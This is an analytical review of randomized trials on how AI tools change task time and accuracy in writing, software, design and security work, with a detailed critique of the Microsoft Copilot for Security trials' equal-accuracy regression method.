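Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used a non-inferiority design in the MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the usual reading by two radiologists in Sweden. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts the fall in radiologists' reading work at 44%. The main concern was cancers found between two screenings, some of which the earlier screening had missed. There were 12% fewer of these with AI. That difference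 may be chance, but the trial only needed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin. Months of follow-up let the researchers count errors that nobody could have seen on the day of the screening.

Paying for quality changes how people work during a trial. A consultant in an experiment loses little by handing in a wrong answer, but might check a real client's report far more carefully. For this reason, Bono's phishing trial used a points system that heavily penalized misses.

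A combined score turns speed and quality into a single number. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used earnings per minute. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each worked on a professional task that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali gave some of them one of 13 AI models at random and the rest none. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. A grade of 2 or more earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned another $15 as a bonus. Earnings per minute are this pay divided by the minutes worked, so they rise if people work faster or if more of them earn the bonus.

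Merali reports that, after adjusting for profession and task, earnings rose 146% with AI, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Merali attributes 53% of the extra $1.06 to speed and 47% to quality. The average grade rose by 0.6 points. Earnings rose by $1.58 a minute in analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 in work that needed several software tools, where the chatbots in the trial could do little.

The 146% is a poor guide to how much more work people finished, because it is measured against $0.73, a starting value from the regression. The plain average rose 71%, from $1.34 without AI to $2.30 with it. Average task time fell by only 101 seconds out of 1,600, or by 143 seconds after adjustment, and either drop could be due to chance.

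Earnings can rise so much more than time falls because Merali averaged each person's rate, and a few very fast workers have very high rates. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, both earn $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and earns $1.50 a minute, while the other takes 46 and earns $0.33. Their average rate has risen by 83%, but together they need 56 minutes instead of 60. A manager with a fixed number of reports to finish would care about the 4 minutes saved.

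The split between speed and quality is also doubtful, because someone who finishes sooner earns the bonus in fewer minutes even if the work is no better. The improvement in grades is the firmer finding, though it had a limit. On analysis and writing tasks, models trained with more computing power got higher grades when they worked alone, but people using them averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. People using the strongest models handed in worse work than those models would have produced alone.

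Any combined score also depends on its weights. Under Merali's bonus, a report graded 5 is worth twice as much as one graded 4, but a report graded 7 is worth no more than one graded 5. With a $5 bonus, the same reports completed in the same time would have produced a smaller gain.

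## What have timed experiments in writing, software and design found?

In the first timed experiments with generative AI, people worked faster and the quality of their work stayed the same or improved, so nobody had to weigh the time saved against added errors. Later trials mostly found smaller time savings, and in one of them AI made experienced programmers slower. The tools improved over the same years, so the difference in results comes mostly from who took part, what they worked on and how researchers measured time.

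### Early experiments with set tasks

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran one of the first randomised trials of generative AI in professional writing, published in *Science* in 2023. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), workers with ChatGPT finished their writing tasks 37% faster, and their work was rated 18% higher for quality. Other summaries round the time saving to 40%.

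A more recent writing experiment found a much smaller saving. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people with an AI writing assistant spent 18.6 minutes writing, 10% less than the 20.6 minutes spent by people without one. The experimenters rewarded some participants for originality and others for technical quality. They suspect that the rewards discouraged people from leaving the writing to the AI, and that reading, judging and revising its suggestions took up much of the time the AI saved.

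The best-known early result in software comes from Sida Peng and colleagues, who recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork to build a basic web server in JavaScript. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster and that less experienced programmers gained more. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 21% to 89%, which is a speed-up factor between 1.3 and 9. The trial therefore shows that Copilot helped on this task, but not precisely by how much.

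The task also suited the tool, because participants could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass and because, as Becker and colleagues point out, Copilot's training data probably contained many similar programs.

Google adapted Peng's task to be closer to its own engineers' daily work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers ten unfamiliar files with 474 lines of code. The engineers had to add a service that writes messages to a log, and they were done when all the tests passed. Half of them, chosen at random, could use three AI features in the company's code editor, which completed lines of code, adjusted pasted code to its new surroundings and turned written requests into code. All the engineers received the same training on these features before the random draw.

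Software recorded how long each engineer spent in the editor and related tools. Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and the others 114, a saving of 16%. The paper's headline figure is 21%, from a regression that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and how often engineers already used AI. The interval around that figure runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted saving could be chance, although the unadjusted difference was statistically significant. Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, so 48 people per group give only a rough estimate. Paradis and colleagues also call the 21% an increase in development speed, but 21% less time means 27% more tasks per hour.

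### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues tested AI on work that people had already planned to do. In their trial, described in the opening section, 16 developers did 246 of their own tasks and took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

These developers knew their code far better than the Google engineers knew theirs. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict rules for accepting new code. METR paid them $150 an hour, and the tasks took about two hours on average. Most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available at the time.

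The slowdown is odd because AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it. A developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped using it, so the worst result should have been no change. Becker and colleagues think the developers kept using it because they believed it was helping.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Checking and cleaning up AI code took about 9% of their time and waiting took another 4%, which together is roughly 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100.

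Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, did not see how AI could do better there than its maintainer.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

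- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

Inexperience with Cursor does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but the slowdown was about as large for those who had, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Developers may also have taken longer because they did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with it, but AI code can be wordier, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. The researchers caution that 246 tasks are too few to settle any of these questions.

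### How well people judge their own speed

The developers in this trial were good at judging how long a task would take, but they wrongly expected AI to save them time. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, and less tiring work may feel quicker. That would explain why developers still believed after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but the researchers had no clear evidence that people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

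People can also underestimate their gains. Lobentanzer reports that Peng's participants thought Copilot had made them about 35% more productive. The measured gain was larger whether they meant time saved (56%) or extra output per hour (126%). In a study of 252 physicians with AI tools that draft their notes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but whether a physician thought so was unrelated to how much their time had changed. People's impressions therefore can't be turned into measurements by applying a standard discount.

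### Why METR does not trust its second trial

In February 2026 METR reported that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and newcomers 4% in its second trial, though either result could be due to chance. In the same post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

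One reason is that many developers refused to take part. By late 2025 they were using agents, AI tools that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, and more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial is therefore missing the developers who expected the most from AI. If they were right, the measured time saving is too small.

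The developers who did join held back some tasks. They had to submit each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so submitting one meant a 50% risk of having to do it without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the trial did not measure those 90% time savings. This bias, too, makes the measured saving too small.

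Both arguments assume that developers know where AI helps, and the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that. TFD (2026) tested this assumption in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, using METR's published data. Tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, and the other tasks took 5% less. That suggests the forecasts are somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

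Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI. Suppose four tasks would take 60, 60, 60 and 300 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for each. The average is 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it. If a developer does similar tasks under both conditions but does not finish the 300-minute one without AI, the average without AI falls to 60 minutes and the measured saving disappears. METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which corrects part of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that take much longer than expected. METR does not state the direction of the bias, but if developers mostly abandon long and tedious tasks, it again makes AI look less useful than it is.

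Agents also make task time harder to measure, because a developer can start one and work on something else until it finishes. Suppose two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, each needs 10 minutes of instructions, 40 minutes of running time and 10 minutes of review. The developer starts the second task as soon as the first agent is running, and finishes both after 70 minutes.

| What the developer records | With AI | Without AI | Time saving |
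|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for each task, added up | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | None |
| Elapsed time for the pair | 70 minutes | 120 minutes | 42% |
| Hands-on time | 40 minutes | 120 minutes | 67% |

A developer could honestly make any of the three records. Adding up the elapsed times counts the same minutes twice and understates the saving. Hands-on time overstates the saving if the developer spends the remaining 30 minutes waiting, or forgets to count the minutes spent switching between tasks. Whether the saving is overstated or understated therefore depends on each developer's habits. Participants also told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

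METR thinks the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits how far its estimates fall short of the true gain. TFD roughly estimated the gap by assuming that half of the people and tasks were missing and that these resembled the ones AI had helped most. That raised the saving from 6% for the whole sample to about 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and does not offer the 20% as a best guess, but even that could be too low if many developers held back tasks like the 20-hour one.

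### Newer trials

The Figma trial gave everyone the same three tasks, so participants could not withhold any. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma and were testing its product, but they had an outside firm recruit the participants and run the sessions. The tasks were to make a dark version of a social media page, add an item to its settings menu and make a comment box pop up on a click. Participants with the AI tool, Figma Make, described the changes they wanted in a chat and could then edit the result by hand.

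Among those who finished, the tool saved 27% of the total time, or about 15 minutes. The average saving across the three tasks, weighted equally, was 20%. The dark version took only about 4.5% less time, which could be chance, but the settings menu took 27% less and the comment box 32% less. The comment box was by far the longest task, so it counts for more in the total.

Product managers saved 35% and designers 17%. The result for designers is fragile because it only just passed the usual significance test, and a different model in the same paper estimates their saving at 3 minutes, which could be due to chance. The tool also sometimes failed to display a design, which slowed its users down, and a later version might avoid that delay.

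*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a very different result from a small industry test. Developers worked on six tasks with time limits, each done by two people with an AI agent and two without. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 attempts with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On one 30-minute task, the developers without AI needed 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. Results from four people on one day can't support an estimate for the whole profession, but they show that newer tools don't always save time.

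*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published by METR on November 30, tries out a design that avoids several problems of METR's earlier trial. All participants work with AI and are randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all have the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new data). Each has eight hours of active working time, not counting time spent waiting for an agent.

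Users of Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up factor of 1.8 or a time saving of 45%. Both times refer to the same level of performance, so quality is equal by design. But this is a pilot with a single task, and it compares two models, so it doesn't show how long the work would take without AI.

### Why the results disagree

| Who took part | What they worked on | Change in task time with AI |
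|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 2023 | Set writing tasks | 37% shorter |
| 95 freelance programmers, 2022 | One set task | 56% shorter (interval 21% to 89%) |
| 96 Google engineers, 2024 | One set task in unfamiliar code | 21% shorter (40% shorter to 3% longer) |
| 16 open-source developers, 2025 | Their own tasks in familiar code | 19% longer (2% to 39%) |
| 10 of the same developers, 2025–26 | Their own tasks | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
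| 47 new developers, 2025–26 | Their own tasks | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| 50 product managers, 2026 | Three set design tasks | 35% shorter |
| 50 designers, 2026 | The same design tasks | 17% shorter |

People tend to gain less from AI on material they know well, which explains much of the pattern. Figma's product managers, who design less often, gained more than its designers, and METR's developers lost the most time on the kinds of task they knew best. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes the same tendency in a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Output rose 26% on average, but mostly among junior staff, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing.

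Google's result doesn't quite fit a simple rule that experts gain less from AI. Its engineers who coded for five or more hours a day seemed to gain more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. But none of the engineers knew the code in the task. Knowing a particular project well may therefore reduce the gain more than general skill does, because AI has least to add when a person already knows where everything is.

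Set tasks also tend to suit AI, because they have to be short, clear and self-contained for researchers to give the same one to many people. Real work includes long and vague jobs, and a person who has an AI tool may not use it. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial of 238 physicians in which two groups got AI tools that draft notes from the conversation during a visit. One tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no clear effect. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits. If the more successful tool changed nothing in the other visits, it cut note-writing time by about 30% in the visits where they used it, which is not far from the figure for set writing tasks.

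Newer tools probably explain much of the change between METR's two trials. AI slowed developers by 19% in the first trial and saved the returning developers 18% of their time in the second. But only ten of the original 16 returned, the intervals of the two estimates overlap, and the second estimate has all the problems described above. Better tools can't explain why freelancers in 2022 gained so much more than METR's developers did with stronger models in 2025.

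The studies also measured time differently. At Google, software recorded the time, so an engineer who thought about the problem away from the computer may have appeared faster than they were. At Figma, a moderator stopped the clock after checking the result. METR's developers reported their own hours, which worked reasonably well until they began running several agents at once.

All of these experiments stop measuring when the task is done, or soon afterwards. In the online experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people with coding agents did better on their first task but understood the code less well, and they were no more accurate when extending it. An experiment that ended after the first task would have measured only the gain.

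## How is a security task timed in an experiment, and how is accuracy held equal?

An analyst can declare an incident solved after ten minutes or two hours, and the ten-minute answer may be wrong. To time such work fairly, researchers stage an attack whose details they know, so that they can score the answers. They then estimate how long the people without AI would have needed to be as accurate as the people with it.

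The best-known example is the trial with 147 security professionals mentioned in the opening section. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes it together with an earlier round with 149 novices. Microsoft, which sells Copilot for Security, ran both rounds through its Office of the Chief Economist.

### Staging the attack

The researchers set up an environment in Defender XDR, the Microsoft software analysts use to view and investigate alerts, and planted traces of two attacks in it. In one, an intruder moved from computer to computer and spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In the other, a fraudster took over a mailbox, sent deceptive emails from it and deleted the sent copies. Because the researchers had planted the evidence, they knew the right answer to every question about it, unlike analysts at the start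 of a real incident.

After an introduction to the software, participants did four tasks. They wrote a short summary of the incident and answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response. Half of them, chosen at random, also had Copilot, which could draft the summary, explain scripts and suggest what to do. The researchers measured the elapsed time for every task, including the 20 seconds or more that Copilot often took to open.

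The novices took part in October 2023 and had basic IT skills but no security training. The professionals, who took part that winter, came from a staffing agency that supplies analysts to large companies, and 110 of the 147 had at least five years of experience.

Two features of this set-up probably favoured Copilot. First, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were closely linked to what the tool can do. They asked participants what a given script does, while in a real attack the analyst must first notice that the script matters. Second, the professionals had none of their usual tools, and many analysts use dozens. The control group was therefore slower than the same people would have been at their own desks, but the trial could not measure by how much.

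### Marks, pay and guessers

Each multiple-choice section was worth 5 points, for a total of 15. Security experts listed 15 key facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model checked how many each summary included. Participants with Copilot could paste in its draft unchanged.

The researchers did not ask the grading model to look for invented claims. An analyst who reports seven key facts and adds three false statements gets the same mark as one who reports seven key facts and nothing false. The grader therefore measured recall but not precision. This matters most for the people who could paste in AI text, and it makes the time savings on summaries the least trustworthy part of the trial.

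Payment also affects how people work against a clock. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) paid for speed and accuracy together. They multiplied each participant's percentile for speed by their percentile for accuracy, then paid $130 to the top tenth of scores, $110 and $90 to the next two tenths, and $70 to everyone else who made an honest effort. Someone who guesses every answer in two minutes scores near zero because their accuracy percentile is so low. Someone at the 70th percentile on both scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which beats the 0.475 of someone at the 95th percentile for speed and the 50th for accuracy.

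Some participants guess. Edelman and colleagues dropped those who scored lower than random guessing would, but many guessers can still pass this test. If all 15 questions had four options, guessing would earn 3.75 points on average, and someone who guessed every answer would have a 54% chance of scoring four or more and staying in the sample.

Dropping people after random assignment can also distort the comparison. Many of the novices without Copilot gave up and guessed or left answers blank, which takes very little time. Removing the worst of them raises the control group's average time and average score, so Copilot appears to save more time but improve accuracy less.

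The accuracy results depend on such choices. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024), a set of slides from May, reports that novices with Copilot were 44% more accurate on the multiple-choice questions and scored 151% higher on the content of their summaries. The white paper from January of that year reports 35% and 80%. Edelman and colleagues had changed their data-cleaning rules and the questions for the grading model after a draft in November 2023, and the slides probably repeat the draft's figures. The slides and the white paper both report a time saving of 26%.

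### What the 2024 trial found

The equal-accuracy time savings below compare the time the Copilot group took with the time the group without Copilot would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | Professionals' score, without and with Copilot | Professionals' time saving | Novices' score, without and with Copilot | Novices' time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident summary (15 facts) | 4.67 and 6.95 | 46.2% | 5.89 and 10.61 | 28.5%* |
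| Script analysis (5 points) | 3.54 and 3.97 | 10.1%* | 2.87 and 3.84 | 22.0% |
| Incident report (5 points) | 3.15 and 3.13 | 20.5% | 2.88 and 3.59 | 16.7% |
| Response (5 points) | 2.95 and 2.97 | 26.3% longer | 2.70 and 3.87 | 19.2%* |
| Overall (15 points) | 9.07 and 9.74 | 23.1% | 7.15 and 9.67 | 25.9% |

*Could be due to chance at the usual 5% level. The overall score covers only the three multiple-choice tasks.

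Copilot improved the novices' answers far more than the professionals', but the two groups' overall time savings were nearly the same. On multiple-choice questions, novices with Copilot scored slightly higher than professionals without it. The professionals' summaries contained fewer of the key facts than the novices' did, with or without Copilot. Experienced analysts probably write shorter summaries, which score lower when graded by the number of facts they include.

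The professionals were probably slower with Copilot on the response task because they had to wait for it to open. Edelman and colleagues point out that this was by far the shortest task, so the wait mattered most there. A 20-second wait would account for the whole 26.3% slowdown if the task took 76 seconds without Copilot. That is quick for a section worth five points, so either the wait was often longer or something else also slowed people down. The professionals' scores hardly differed with and without Copilot, so the extra time did not make them noticeably more accurate.

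*From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of AI in security work, cites the slowdown as evidence that experts can lose time to errors and over-reliance, but the trial did not test that explanation. The paper also draws on the trial for its assumption that analysts work 22–26% faster with AI, and notes that the evidence does not separately measure the effort of correcting wrong AI output.

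The 22% is the overall time saving in a second set of results for professionals in the same white paper, where Copilot users were 39% faster on summaries, 14% on scripts and 19% on incident reports. Edelman and colleagues describe the same statistical method for both sets and do not explain why the results differ. They state that, apart from the response task, novices and professionals never differed by more than five percentage points, but their tables show differences of 12 points for scripts and 18 for summaries.

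### How the adjustment works

The novices without Copilot finished only 5 minutes later than those with it, at least partly because so many had given up. Comparing the two average times would make the control group look faster than it was, because its members left questions blank. Bono and Xu add that paying participants for speed makes skipping rational, since a participant may see that a hard question will take too long to be worth answering.

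Their trial shows the solution most clearly, because its appendix sets out the calculation. They recruited 182 freelancers, dropped one who had finished implausibly fast and scored worse than random guessing, and randomly gave half of the group Copilot. The participants used Entra and Intune, which are real tools for managing accounts and devices, with simulated data for a small organisation. They had to find out why users could not sign in, explain how a device policy would affect the people it covered, and work out why a device broke the rules. Everyone could use other tools, and a quarter of the control group said they had used some other AI, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures what Copilot adds for people who can already use a chatbot.

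The questions were worth 11 points in total. Some had one correct option, some asked participants to select all the correct options, and three required a written answer, which a language model checked for key facts. The Copilot group averaged 6.97 points and the control group 5.18.

The calculation estimates how long the control group would have needed to reach 6.97. It uses the control group alone and starts by fitting a straight line to its members' times and scores:

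T = a + b × A

Here T is a person's total time in minutes and A is their score. The slope b is the number of extra minutes that go with each extra point. Ordinary least squares fits a and b by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the actual times and the line.

Such a line always passes through the group's average time and average score. The predicted time at the Copilot group's average score is therefore

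predicted time = control group's average time + b × (Copilot group's average score − control group's average score)

The minutes saved at equal accuracy are the predicted time minus the Copilot group's average time. Dividing those minutes by the predicted time gives the percentage of time saved.

The incident report in the earlier example takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it. Suppose the reports written without AI average 5 marks and those written with AI average 7, and that in the group without AI, reports take 4 minutes longer on average for each extra mark. The predicted time for a 7-mark report without AI is then 60 + 4 × 2 = 68 minutes. The saving is 23 minutes out of 68, or 34%, compared with 25% before the adjustment.

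Bono and Xu reject the simpler method of putting everyone in one regression to estimate the effects of Copilot and accuracy together, because it assumes that an extra minute adds the same number of points in both groups. Someone with Copilot might find a missing fact in one minute by asking for it, while someone without Copilot might spend ten minutes reading logs.

Finally, the researchers estimate the margin of error with a method called the bootstrap. They draw a new control group at random from the people in the real one, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeat the whole calculation. Doing this many times shows how much the saving would vary with a different set of people.

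In Bono and Xu's results, the predicted time was 63.10 minutes and the Copilot group's average was 44.29. The difference of 18.81 minutes is 29.8% of the predicted time, and that percentage is their headline figure. (Elsewhere the paper gives the saving as 18.23 minutes.) Their table lists the 63.10 minutes under "Control", but this is a prediction from the fitted line, not the control group's measured average. The paper does not report the measured average, so readers cannot tell how much of the 29.8% comes from the adjustment.

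### Adding up the parts

Bono and Xu also ran the calculation separately for each type of question and for each of the three scenarios. The times for the parts add up to the total for the Copilot group, as they should, but not for the control group.

| How the session is divided | Predicted time without Copilot | Time with Copilot | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 63.10 minutes | 44.29 minutes | 29.8% |
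| Three scenarios, added up | 64.80 minutes | 44.29 minutes | 31.7% |
| Three question types, added up | 73.56 minutes | 44.30 minutes | 39.8% |

The control group's real time was the same however it is divided, so the gap of more than ten minutes between the first row and the last must come from the adjustment, which uses a line with its own slope for each part. Ten minutes is over half the trial's reported saving.

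The last row isn't necessarily the right one. When the questions are grouped by type, most of the predicted time is for the written answers. The control group averaged 0.67 points out of 3 on these, and the line had to predict the group's time at a score of 1.66, its largest extrapolation beyond the data. But a method that can put the saving at 30% or 40%, depending on how the researchers group the questions, doesn't justify a headline figure with two decimal places.

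### Where the line can mislead

The slope is a poor measure of how much longer a person must work to earn one more point, because it compares different people, some of whom are better at the job. Suppose two skilled analysts each take 40 minutes and score 8, while two weaker ones each take 60 minutes and score 4. The slope is then minus 5 minutes per point, even if each of the four could earn another point with 5 more minutes of work.

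If a group with AI then averages 7 points in 40 minutes, the line predicts that the control group would need 45 minutes to match it, less than the 50 minutes it actually took to score 6. The control group would really need 55 minutes, so the estimated saving is 11% when it should be 27%.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) offers direct evidence that ability has this effect in reverse engineering, the security work of finding out what a program does without its source code. On tasks without AI, experts scored 4.79 out of 8 for understanding and novices 3.12, and the experts also earned more points per minute. Averaged over tasks with and without AI, experts took about 67 minutes and novices about 70. A line fitted to time and score across these participants would suggest that understanding more takes no extra time.

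Even among people of equal ability, faster answers can be more accurate, because people who can choose when to stop tend to answer quickly when they are confident and keep searching when they are not. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), a paper in economic theory, explains this pattern. It cites experiments in which speed and accuracy went together under normal conditions, but the expected trade-off appeared once people were rewarded for speed.

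Both problems probably arose in the questions with one correct option. Bono and Xu found a negative slope there and suggest that people who knew the answer gave it at once, while the rest gained little by searching the web. Copilot users took 12.02 minutes on these questions, 25% longer than the 9.60 minutes predicted without it. About two thirds of the extra time came from the first question, where they seem to have been learning how to use the tool. Without that question, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

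The same slope also affected the comparison by experience. In device management, Copilot appeared to save 30.2% of the time for people with more than three years of experience and 12.6% for the others, though the difference could be chance. Bono and Xu trace the 12.6% figure to the less experienced people in the control group, who had driven the negative slope. These figures are therefore not good evidence that Copilot helps more experienced people more.

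The result also depends on which way the line is fitted, a choice that the trial papers do not discuss. Regressing time on accuracy gives the average time of people who scored 6.97. A manager wants to know how long typical people would have to work before they could expect to score 6.97, which requires regressing accuracy on time. The two lines agree only if time and accuracy are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the second line makes the adjustment four times as large. In the incident report example, the 8 extra minutes become 32, and the saving rises from 34% to 51%. Both lines compare different people, so the second is no more trustworthy than the first.

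The prediction also extends far beyond the control group's average. When participants had to explain the effects of a device policy, those without Copilot averaged 0.18 points out of 1 and those with it 0.69. By the fitted line, the control group would need 19.27 minutes to reach 0.69, compared with 5.43 for the Copilot group. Few people in the control group can have scored that high, so the estimate assumes that the trend among low scores continues in a straight line. Later points are usually harder to get than the first ones, and if that is true here, 19 minutes is too short. Some people would also never have found the answer, however long they looked.

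The bootstrap leaves out part of the uncertainty because it draws new control groups but keeps the same Copilot group. It treats that group's averages of 44.29 minutes and 6.97 points as exact, though a different set of Copilot users would have had different averages. If those averages are as uncertain as the control group's prediction, the true margin of error is about 41% wider than the published one. The overall result would very likely hold with the wider margin, but some of the results for single tasks might not.

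Differences in ability and lucky guesses flatten the regression line and make the time saving look too small, while dropping fast guessers from the control group makes it look too large. Copilot users in these trials were on average both faster and more accurate, which is a productivity gain even without the regression. These faults therefore cast doubt only on the size of the gain, at least as far as the marks capture the quality of the work.

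### A trial that printed both times

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports the control group's actual time in a trial of another Microsoft tool, so it shows how much the adjustment can matter. The tool suggests changes to access policies, the rules that decide who may sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. The researchers recruited 162 freelance administrators and gave 79 of them the agent's suggestions. Most had more than three years of experience.

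Participants had to find two overlapping policies and merge them, spot which standard policies were missing, plan the gradual rollout of a new policy, and bring new users under existing policies. The group with the agent averaged 2.66 out of 4 points, 48% more than the control group's 1.80.

The control group took 61.86 minutes on average and the AI group took 40.40, a saving of 35%. At equal accuracy, the saving was 43%. The adjustment must have put the control group's time at about 71 minutes, 9 more than it actually took, which raised the speed-up factor from 1.53 to about 1.75. The 35% figure is safer because it uses the measured times, although any time the control group saved by giving up makes the AI group's saving look smaller.

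The line fails on one of the four tasks, finding missing policies. This task is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The control group scored 0.15 in 4.46 minutes, which suggests that many people tried briefly and moved on. The other group scored about 0.45 in 3.29 minutes. The published saving at equal accuracy is 31%, which implies a predicted time of about 4.8 minutes for the control group to reach the same score. It is implausible that people who had found almost nothing in four and a half minutes would have tripled their score with another 20 seconds. The slope was nearly flat, probably because extra time didn't help people who had no idea where to look, so the 31% hardly corrects for accuracy.

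For merging policies and adding users, Bono and colleagues skipped the regression and compared only people who had answered correctly. Those with the agent merged the policies in 13.02 minutes, against 32.58 for those without it, which is 60% less time. They added users in 45% less time. This method avoids the problem of the slope but has the same problem as Figma's design trial, which counted only finishers. When adding users, 76% of the agent group were correct but only 49% of the control group. The comparison is therefore between the stronger half of the control group and three quarters of the agent group, and probably understates the time the agent saved.

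The groups were also slightly uneven by chance. In the control group, 24% had three years of experience or less, compared with 16% in the other group. The researchers found that this affected only accuracy in the merging task, and they corrected for it.

### How much time people think they saved

The Microsoft trials also asked Copilot users how much time the tool had saved them. Novices in the first trial estimated 38 minutes on average, but the control group finished only 5 minutes later, so the novices overestimated the saving roughly sevenfold.

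Edelman and colleagues defend the novices' estimate of 38 minutes saved by suggesting that the novices may have been estimating how long equally good work would have taken without Copilot, while the control group may have cut its work short. At the measured equal-accuracy saving of 25.9%, 38 minutes would be right only if the work would have taken about 147 minutes without Copilot and 109 with it. The white paper reports savings in percentages, so we can't tell from it whether the sessions were that long.

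Other trials make the defence harder to accept. Edelman's slides describe one in which 147 freelancers did office work, such as finding information in emails and catching up on a missed meeting. Copilot users were 29% faster, with no significant difference in accuracy, so in estimating their savings they did not have to allow for extra time to reach the same accuracy without Copilot. They still said it had saved them 36 minutes, while the measured saving was 12 minutes.

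The IT administrators did somewhat better. Their measured time saving was 18 minutes at equal accuracy. Of those with Copilot, 64.5% believed they had saved more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% believed they had saved more than 30.

Bono and Xu attribute the overestimates to people enjoying Copilot and being glad to have it. Their survey suggests more specifically that the work may have felt quicker because it was less tiring, as it may have for METR's developers. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how draining the work was, the control group rated it 37 and Copilot users rated it 21. Less tiring work matters to an analyst on a night shift, but a company that planned its staffing around 38 saved minutes would soon be short of people.

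### Trials outside Microsoft

The researchers who ran these three trials all worked for Microsoft or on its behalf, and they chose tasks that suited its products. They also published unfavourable results, such as the slower response task. No independent team appears to have repeated any of the three trials. Other researchers have timed different tools and security work, using designs that avoid some of the faults above.

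The study closest in subject is by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, with Dropzone AI, whose tool investigates alerts. It randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the tool. Those with the tool finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The association's analysts handled the data, but Dropzone is a paying member that supported the project, so this is not an independent test either.

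Its accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. The association's announcement reports 22% greater accuracy with the tool on the first alert and 29% on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are gains of only 13% and 5%. The two sets may come from different measures. If "61% faster" means a 61% gain in speed, the time saving is only 38%.

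Basque and colleagues, who are university researchers, ran their experiment without a vendor. They had 24 experts and 24 novices each reverse engineer two programs, with AI features switched on for one of the two, chosen at random. Each person got a $50 gift card for completing both, whatever the result. To combine speed and quality, the researchers divided the score for understanding by the minutes taken. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from the experts'. The experts' rate did not improve significantly.

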